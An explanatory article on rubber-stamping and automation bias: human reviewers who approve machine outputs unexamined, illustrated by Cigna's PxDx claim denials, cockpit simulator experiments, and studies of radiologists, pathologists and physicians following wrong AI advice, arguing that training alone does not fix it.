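# Rubber-stamping of machine outputs by human decision-makers, and why training alone does not prevent it

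## What it means to rubber-stamp a machine's output

A person rubber-stamps a machine's output by approving it without doing the examination that approval implies. The output may be a risk score for a suspect, a flagged insurance claim, a suggested diagnosis or a text drafted by a language model. Many institutions require a person to sign off on such outputs before they take effect, and rely on that person to stop mistakes. Researchers who study automation have long asked whether people in this position do stop them, and the question now matters to hospitals, police forces, welfare offices and insurers. One common remedy is to teach the people who sign how the machines work and where they fail. Others argue that the problem lies mostly in the conditions under which people sign, and that institutions have to change those conditions.

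### The Cigna case

The American health insurer Cigna provides an unusually well-documented example. In March 2023 the newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It uses a list that pairs tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them. When a claim contains a pairing that is not on the list, the software marks it for denial, and a medical director, a physician whom Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denial. According to internal documents that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who added that a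 batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna used PxDx to avoid the cost of reviewing claims. Ordinarily, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, which former executives told ProPublica can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Paying a small claim was cheaper than reviewing it. PxDx removed the review, which made small claims worth denying. When Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list in 2014, its officials expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim.

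Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the PxDx denials. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test to check for a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed one. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no previously documented deficiency, although the test had been ordered to check for one. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In one corporate document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In another part of Cigna's business, prior authorization under its Medicare Advantage plans, policyholders appealed about one denial in five, and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned, according to figures that the chair of a congressional committee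 cited in May 2023 and ProPublica reported. People presumably appeal the least justified denials first, so the 80% figure cannot be applied to denials in general.

Cigna disputes much of this. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In a statement that Hilton (2025) quotes in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company said the review takes place only after treatment, so no patient loses care through it. It also said that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim, and that PxDx is an industry-standard process "not powered by AI or an algorithm". In its answer in court, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds, but admitted using the process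 to determine whether certain high-volume, low-cost services are medically necessary. The important question here is whether a doctor examined anything, not whether a lookup list is an algorithm. Alan Muney, the physician who led the system's development, agrees with its critics that no doctor did. He told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the claims PxDx identifies, but he defends it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

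The figures have not been tested at trial. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. It also found that PxDx had never handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna had filed a sworn declaration saying so and the three had no evidence against it. But the judge let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go forward. Under Cigna's plans, a medical director decides what is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because doctors operate PxDx. The judge replied that this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a related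 point of California law, the judge added that, on the plaintiffs' allegations, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, a court has to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

By late August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of patients, with written arguments on that request running to March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

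### What a reviewer is for

PxDx is a decision aid, an automated system that gives a person a recommendation, score, alert, draft or summary to act on. A decision aid can be a simple list of rules or a neural network. In England, Durham Constabulary used one called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers then decided about custody or rehabilitation. Polish job centres used another between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help each person received.

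The reviewer is the person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Institutions expect this person to catch errors, but also to supply context the machine lacks and to take responsibility for the decision. For example, a welfare system may have no rule for an applicant whose hardship left no paperwork, but a caseworker can phone to find out more. When a named doctor signs a denial letter and the patient objects, a court or regulator can ask about that doctor's reasoning.

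Regulators value human review because it can happen before a machine's output takes effect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes this period as the critical window in which a person can still prevent harm. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and other laws impose comparable duties elsewhere. Human review also lets institutions use an imperfect system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and according to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would notice. Many oncologists did not have the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge its recommendations.

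There is serious doubt that a person can do this job at all. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes at length, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic system because it works better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. If the machine's calculations are too fast or too complex to follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Her objection is strongest when there is no evidence a person could check independently of the machine, as with a forecast of events years away. It is much weaker in van Terheyden's case, where the outside reviewer needed only the medical record.

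### Approval without examination

To rubber-stamp a machine's output is to approve it without reviewing it. The Maryland Insurance Administration used the term this way when ProPublica described PxDx to it, replying that medical directors would struggle to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software without any additional review". If two doctors sign the same correct denial but only one has read the file, only the other has rubber-stamped it, even though the paperwork is identical.

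A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The EDPS presents HART as a classic case of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's cue instead of searching for information oneself, citing as evidence that officers frequently followed the score. Officers who had studied each suspect's file and found the score sensible would also have followed it frequently. The Cigna evidence is stronger because it concerns the examination itself. It includes the seconds spent and former employees' accounts that medical directors saw no patient records.

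A reviewer who examines a case can still decide it wrongly. The Cigna doctor who rejected van Terheyden's appeal cited the patient's records, so the doctor or someone acting for them had presumably consulted those records, but the decision was still wrong. That was bad judgement, which needs a different remedy from rubber-stamping.

How much examination an approval requires depends on the question. As the EDPS points out, a person needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. A second or so might be enough to confirm that someone is driving. On the most charitable reading of Cigna's position, PxDx denials are just as simple, because the codes either match or don't and the patient's file would add nothing. The public Medicare and Medicaid programmes automatically block wrongly coded claims, but they do not use that system to reject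 payment on medical grounds. Cigna's letter to van Terheyden gave a medical ground, and the information needed to assess it was in his file.

Researchers also need terms for whether reviewers' decisions are correct, however they reached them. For example, a hospital pharmacist might use software that proposes doses and warns of dangerous drug combinations.

- **Over-reliance** is accepting an output that is wrong. The software proposes 50 milligrams where the patient's chart calls for 5, and the pharmacist approves 50.
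- **Under-reliance** is rejecting an output that is right. The software warns that two drugs interact dangerously, and the pharmacist dismisses the warning as one more false alarm.
- **Appropriate reliance** is accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. The pharmacist heeds the warning and corrects the dose.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little both cause harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how prosecutors relied on the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system and wrongly charged 736 sub-postmasters, despite substantial evidence that the system was in error. The paper also describes a case involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system in which a bias against the automation caused the harm.

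Rubber-stamping and over-reliance overlap but are different. A reviewer who approves everything unread over-relies only when the machine is wrong, and if that is rare, the results can look excellent. Suppose a decision aid is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. Blanket approval lets through 50 errors. A diligent reviewer who catches 30 of them but also overturns 40 correct outputs ends up with 60 errors, 10 more than blanket approval. This invented example illustrates the main argument for deference, and anyone who wants reviewers to examine more has to show that the examination is good enough to be worthwhile. But counting errors leaves out their severity, and 50 missed overdoses are not the same harm as 50 needless phone calls to a ward. It also leaves out the false assurance given to the patient, the regulator and the hospital's management, who all believe that a second check took place.

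### The argument against relying on training

The claim that training cannot solve the problem on its own rests on four premises.

1. Reviewers who receive a machine's output tend to stop seeking independent information about the case.
2. They stop because checking takes effort, because their attention is limited and because their incentives favour speed, more than because they do not know that the machine can fail.
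3. AI literacy training, which teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to evaluate their outputs, acts mainly on ignorance.
4. Changes to the decision environment (the interface, the order of information, the time allowed, the incentives and the rules) act on the other causes.

If all four premises are true, training leaves most of the problem unsolved, and institutions have to redesign the setting in which reviewers decide. Advocates of redesign usually want most of all to reduce the time and effort a reviewer needs to find out whether an output is correct, by showing the reviewer the evidence behind it in a form they can check. The premises don't establish that this is the best change, since someone could accept all four and still think that lighter caseloads or better incentives would achieve more than making outputs easier to check.

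Cigna fits the second premise well. Its medical directors were licensed physicians, and two of its former doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients and that the claims it sent for denial lacked basic information. They didn't need training to see this, but a monthly scorecard showed how fast they cleared PxDx cases, and the procedure never required them to open a file. The EDPS describes a similar problem with Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax data against welfare recipients' declared income and issued debt notices. Staff understood enough to override the system and in theory had the power to do so, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

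These cases are extreme, though. Cigna built PxDx so that nobody would have to look, so it is poor evidence for the first premise, which is about what people do when they are free to look and have reason to. A radiologist who reads a scan with a computer's suggestion beside it is in a very different position. A smaller example fits the premise better. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, who had tested the company's Autopilot and grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was "not a recommended use". No manager was demanding speed, and he failed to keep his attention on the road even though he knew the rule.

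Ignorance is still a real cause of rubber-stamping. Kahn and colleagues group the influences on automation bias under the user, the technical design and the organisation. Among the user influences, they call misunderstanding of a system's capabilities a significant contributor to harm, and they recommend qualification standards for users. In the Polish job centres, the EDPS lists insufficient training and unclear guidelines as causes, alongside excessive workloads and local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. Training might have helped those advisers recognise a bad classification, but it would not have given them permission to change it.

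Any one of these premises could be false, and the right policy would depend on which one. If reviewers do look for independent information but misjudge it, they need more skill in their own field. If ignorance is the main cause, or if training also changes habits of attention, training may be enough. The worst case is that the fourth premise is false, and neither courses nor redesigned screens and rules get reviewers to examine what they sign. An institution would then have to make the machine reliable enough to act without a reviewer, or stop using it for the decision.

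## Automation bias and the experiments that defined it

Researchers first looked in aircraft cockpits for evidence that people stop seeking information once a machine has given them an answer. By the 1990s, flight computers were planning routes, calculating fuel use and diagnosing faults. The aviation industry had pushed for them partly because human error contributed to so many accidents. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka argued that these aids could cause errors of their own, and called the tendency behind such errors automation bias. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

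An automated cue is whatever the machine presents to a person, such as a warning light, a diagnosis or a recommended action. The absence of an alert is also a cue, because a pilot can take it to mean that all is well. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a good enough answer most of the time with little effort, and trusting a result because a computer has checked it is usually a good one. Vigilant information seeking means looking at everything else that bears on the decision, such as cockpit gauges or a patient's records. Processing means comparing those findings with the machine's output and deciding which to believe.

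Automation bias means using a computer's message in place of other evidence rather than alongside it. A pilot shows the bias by relying on the message without checking the gauges. If the message is right, checking doesn't change the outcome, so experimenters plant failures and count the errors that follow.

Those errors come in two kinds. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, a pilot shuts down an engine because the computer reports a fire, although the engine's gauges read normal. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and does not correct a drift in altitude. No alert sounds, but the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight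 plan.

A pilot can avoid a commission error by checking one message when it appears, but avoiding an omission error requires scanning the instruments constantly without a prompt. Similarly, a radiologist can recheck a spot the software has marked but must search the whole image for one it has missed.

### The false fire warning

In a simulator study published in 1992 by Mosier and two colleagues, an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots using it shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

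The 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and two other researchers tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade report on this research, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots were preparing, the experimenters reminded them that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the crew alerting system displayed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

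These pilots knew the rule and had just heard a reminder of it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what they did. Experienced pilots in the study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining how they reached their decisions, tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been present. The pilots may have filled in the gaps afterwards, or glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected. Either way, a reviewer's sincere statement that they checked the evidence is weak proof that they did.

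The experiment could not show that the automation caused the lapses. People also miss things on instrument panels when they work without automation, and the experiment did not compare these pilots with others who handled the same events unaided.

### With and without the aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA made that comparison in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Every student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered their red zones. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, but that their other instruments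 were always accurate. A student who noticed a conflict had no reason to believe the aid over the instruments.

Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for the twelve failures come from subtracting averages in Skitka's report.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
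|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked properly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

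The aid still raised the students' overall score by five correct responses per 100 events. They gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their score once it failed on roughly one event in five. People probably check more as an aid gets worse, so the real threshold could be higher.

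Most of the students knew that the aid was fallible, and on average they underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

The subjects were undergraduates participating for course credit, and the joystick task demanded attention throughout. But carelessness does not easily explain the size of the gap, since the unaided students did the same joystick task and almost never missed the same events. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, although training specifically about these errors reduced commission errors.

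### Overlooked or overruled

A student who followed a wrong directive might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and believed the aid anyway. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave other students written scenarios that told them what both the aid and the gauges showed. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

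Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Averages were also close to zero in two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they check them and discount what they find. Skitka considered this encouraging, since remedies for discounting would be "very, very difficult if not impossible to construct".

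The conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios made weighing the evidence unusually easy. Students read each source's reliability as a percentage and had nothing else to attend to, whereas reviewers seldom know how reliable a machine is on the case in front of them. The average also hides differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

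The car and nuclear scenarios suggested another explanation for some commission errors. When only one source indicated a need to act, students tended to follow it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the nuclear scenario, this tendency was strongest when failing to act could have released radioactivity. Automated aids mostly prompt people to act, so some apparent deference to a machine may be reluctance to ignore an alarm. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine may have felt the same reluctance.

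### How large and how general the effect is

By 2012 researchers had studied automation bias well beyond aviation. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 papers that year and concluded that the bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in the law article *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). In the clinical studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians without an aid would get 40 of 100 difficult cases wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that to about 50.

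That is a far smaller effect than in the 1999 experiment, where students whose aid failed to flag an event missed it more than thirteen times as often as students without an aid. The main reason is probably that the tasks differed in difficulty. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it is in the red, so students without an aid hardly ever failed. Doctors working on hard cases make many mistakes unaided, which leaves less room for a machine to add to them. There is no single rate of automation bias that an institution could apply to its own reviewers. These figures also cover only cases where the machine is wrong, so the number of bad decisions in everyday work depends on how often that happens.

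### Complacency, anchoring and trust

Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, typically when other tasks compete for attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. Automation bias can occur without competing tasks. A 2017 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found it among people doing a single job, such as interpreting heart tracings or looking for cancer on scans.

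In practice, complacency and automation bias overlap. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in one experiment and 75% in another. These participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly. Among participants who had checked all the necessary information, only a minority made the error. Failing to check a recommendation is much the same lapse as failing to watch an automatic process, and an omission error can be an example of both.

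Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to pull later estimates towards it. Someone who hears "about 70%" before judging a proportion tends to give an answer nearer to 70 than they otherwise would, whether the number came from a machine, a colleague or a roll of the dice. An anchored reviewer may study the case carefully and still end up too close to the first figure, whereas a reviewer with automation bias in the 1996 sense accepts the figure without studying the case carefully. Both reviewers' answers move towards the machine's, so an experiment that measures only this movement cannot distinguish anchoring from automation bias.

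Trust in a machine is an attitude that may be justified, but low trust does not guarantee that people will check the machine's output. The students in the 1999 experiment underrated their aid and still relied on it instead of checking for themselves. It is also uncertain how much it matters that the advice comes from a machine. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three experiments in which people making decisions about teachers were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the third, which involved civil servants, participants were less likely to follow the algorithm.

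A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, points the other way. Participants judged whether another player would cooperate with them, then received advice labeled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when an "AI" recommended it. The same kind of advice from an "expert" had no significant effect. The 1999 experiment cannot settle the matter because it compared an automated aid with no aid, not with a human colleague calling out the same events.

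### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues, writing in *Philosophy & Technology*, divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, which they regard as deference, the person has attended to that evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating its judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

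In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. On the simpler prescribing tasks, incorrect decision support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice to be wrong.

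The 1996 definition mainly describes the weak form, but some recent writers use the term for something closer to the strong one. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as accepting recommendations "while disregarding contradictory information". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors as following incorrect advice despite already having clinical information against it. Two studies that report rates of "automation bias" can therefore be measuring different behaviour.

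Jovchevski and colleagues also count contradictory evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction and find it without unreasonable effort. They exclude errors caused by an impossible workload. On this view, if Cigna's medical directors had no realistic chance to open the patients' files, they were rubber-stamping denials without showing automation bias. The distinction is useful because it keeps an employer from blaming its reviewers' psychology for conditions it set.

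The strong form is harder to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues rely on a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched from their own assessment to a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases. In the other 38, which Jovchevski and colleagues count as strong automation bias, it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such switches more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

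One objection is that the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence, and it may be sensible for an unsure expert to defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities justify, however confident the person is. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, while an AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate. They argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased, and the officer's lack of confidence does not excuse it.

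The loan officer example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system about this applicant. Jovchevski and colleagues identify no such reason for the pathologists. Their count also depends on how the switches turned out, since the same willingness to switch produced the 29 improvements. The split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives little evidence that the pathologists gained from switching, but it does not show that switching was unreasonable. Klingbeil's experiment is better evidence for the strong form, because its participants had a definite view of the other player and many acted against it when the advice was labelled as AI.

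Manzey and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that people can make commission errors in three ways: by checking incompletely, by discounting contrary information, and by "looking-but-not-seeing". The third is another hard case, in which an operator opens the right display but does not register the contrary reading on it. The operator has consulted the evidence, which rules out the weak form, but is not aware of what it shows, which rules out the strong one. Software that logged which screens the operator opened would record a proper check. Some of the pilots who remembered absent cues may similarly have looked at the instruments without taking in what they showed.

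A better interface has the best chance of correcting the weak form. If the contrary evidence appears next to the recommendation, operators can check it at a glance, and Skitka's scenarios suggest that people can weigh the two sensibly once both are in view. For an operator who looks at the evidence but doesn't take it in, the display would also have to point out the conflict, for instance by marking a gauge reading that disagrees with the computer's diagnosis. This works only where software can compare the two, and it gives the operator another automated cue to rely on.

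Showing the loan officer the evidence again would achieve little, because the officer already knows what is wrong with the system's data. Jovchevski and colleagues still think design can help in such cases, and they propose tools that make people stop and reflect on a recommendation before acting on it. The officer would then have to be willing to overrule a system that is usually right on the basis of a judgement that felt uncertain.

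## How often experts follow wrong advice from current AI

The cockpit experiments are decades old and used simple aids. Studies have since tested whether experts also follow wrong advice from modern AI, mostly in medicine, where researchers can check a doctor's answer against a biopsy or a cell count. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, radiologists' accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong. In another, pathologists abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice in only 7% of cases.

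### An invented AI for reading mammograms

The larger figure comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious. Each image was shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

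| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, radiologists in all three experience groups did almost equally well. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced misrated more than half of the mammograms.

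The table compares good advice with bad advice and doesn't show how radiologists score without any. Working alone, they might have scored below 80%, in which case part of the 60-point gap is due to correct suggestions raising their scores.

The experiment may also be a poor guide to practice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than with systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. Suppose wrong advice makes a very experienced radiologist misrate an extra 37 of every 100 mammograms where it appears. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would then cause about 11 extra errors per 100 mammograms, and one that is wrong 2% of the time would cause fewer than one. But people also watch a reliable aid less closely, so radiologists might catch a smaller share of a good system's mistakes than they did in the experiment.

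Results from real screening are much more encouraging. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload was 44% lower. The trial measured the net effect of AI support, not how often radiologists followed the system's mistakes.

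A smaller study in the same review did look at those mistakes. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. Unlike the mammography experiment, this study had an unaided baseline, but the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

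### One set of mistakes, several percentages

A study of endoscopists shows how much the choice of measure matters. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, tested 22 doctors on videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In one part of the study, the doctors judged each video alone and then again with a working AI system that highlighted suspicious areas, giving 1,034 pairs of judgements. In 20 of these pairs, the AI was wrong and a doctor who had been right switched to a wrong answer.

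Those 20 switches can be expressed as very different rates, which follow from the study's counts:

| What the 20 switches are a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 1,034 | 1.9% |
| All judgements where the AI was wrong | 154 | 13.0% |
| All changes of mind | 122 | 16.4% |
| Judgements where the doctor was first right and the AI was wrong | 70 | 28.6% |

The last rate comes closest to measuring how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, because the error was possible only in those 70 cases. The first rate is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often this will happen in daily work, if its own AI makes errors about as often.

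The measure used in the mammography experiment gives an even larger number here. With the AI, the endoscopists were right in 81% of the cases it got right and 36% of the cases it got wrong, a gap of about 45 points. But the gap was already 27 points before they saw the AI's answer, because the videos that misled the AI were also hard for people. On those videos, the AI's advice lowered the endoscopists' accuracy from 45% to 36%.

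The 7% figure comes from the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues used as evidence of strong automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the 28 experts judged 20 images alone and then again two weeks later with the AI's estimates. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%.

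As in the first row of the endoscopy table, the 7% is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where the error was possible must be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimated 24% one week might well estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided.

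The mammography result can also be expressed as a share of all readings. Wrong suggestions accompanied 30% of the 40 test images, and the inexperienced radiologists misrated about 80% of those images, or 24% of all their readings. The equivalent for the very experienced radiologists is 16%. Some of these errors would have happened without the wrong suggestions. The different denominators therefore explain much, but not all, of the gap between 60 points and 7%.

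Differences between the tasks explain some of the remaining gap. A pathologist could move a long way towards the AI's estimate without crossing 25%, so many shifts didn't count as errors, whereas a radiologist who chose the wrong BI-RADS category always made one. The pathologists had also first assessed every image on their own, while the radiologists saw a suggestion from the start.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured the smaller shifts. On average, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight in the experts' final estimates as their own first estimates did. It had much more weight when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate (0.74, against 0.26 for the expert's own) than when it was further away (0.30, against 0.64). Part of that difference could come from experts improving their estimates by looking at the image again, rather than from any judgement about the AI. Still,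 the AI made the experts more accurate overall. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, even though the system was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

### False statements in a fluent text

Unlike an AI that reads images and gives one answer about one case, a language model can produce a page of text with one false sentence that the reader has to find. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, by the physician Sam Ashoo (2026), describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 in which junior clinicians received medical information written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

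This result is worse than most from imaging, but it measures something different, since a clinician can overlook a false sentence and still choose the right treatment. Detection also depends on how plausible the false statements are and whether the reader already knows the facts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the clinicians were early in their careers and worked on simulated cases.

Specialists working in their own field did much better in a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists assessed patients with help from AMIE, Google's medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most hallucinations, and the assessments contained fewer errors overall. Many of the false statements were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a feature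 of a heart scan missing from the scan report. A cardiologist can quickly check either against the patient's file. The 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they did not notice.

### Physicians whose patients contradicted the AI

A reviewer who cannot judge a single output might still learn that a system is unreliable by seeing the results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

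The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Drug worked equally for everyone | Drug did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
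| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians prescribed according to the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, their opinion of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how they used the drug. Members of the public had behaved the same way in an earlier study by the same researchers.

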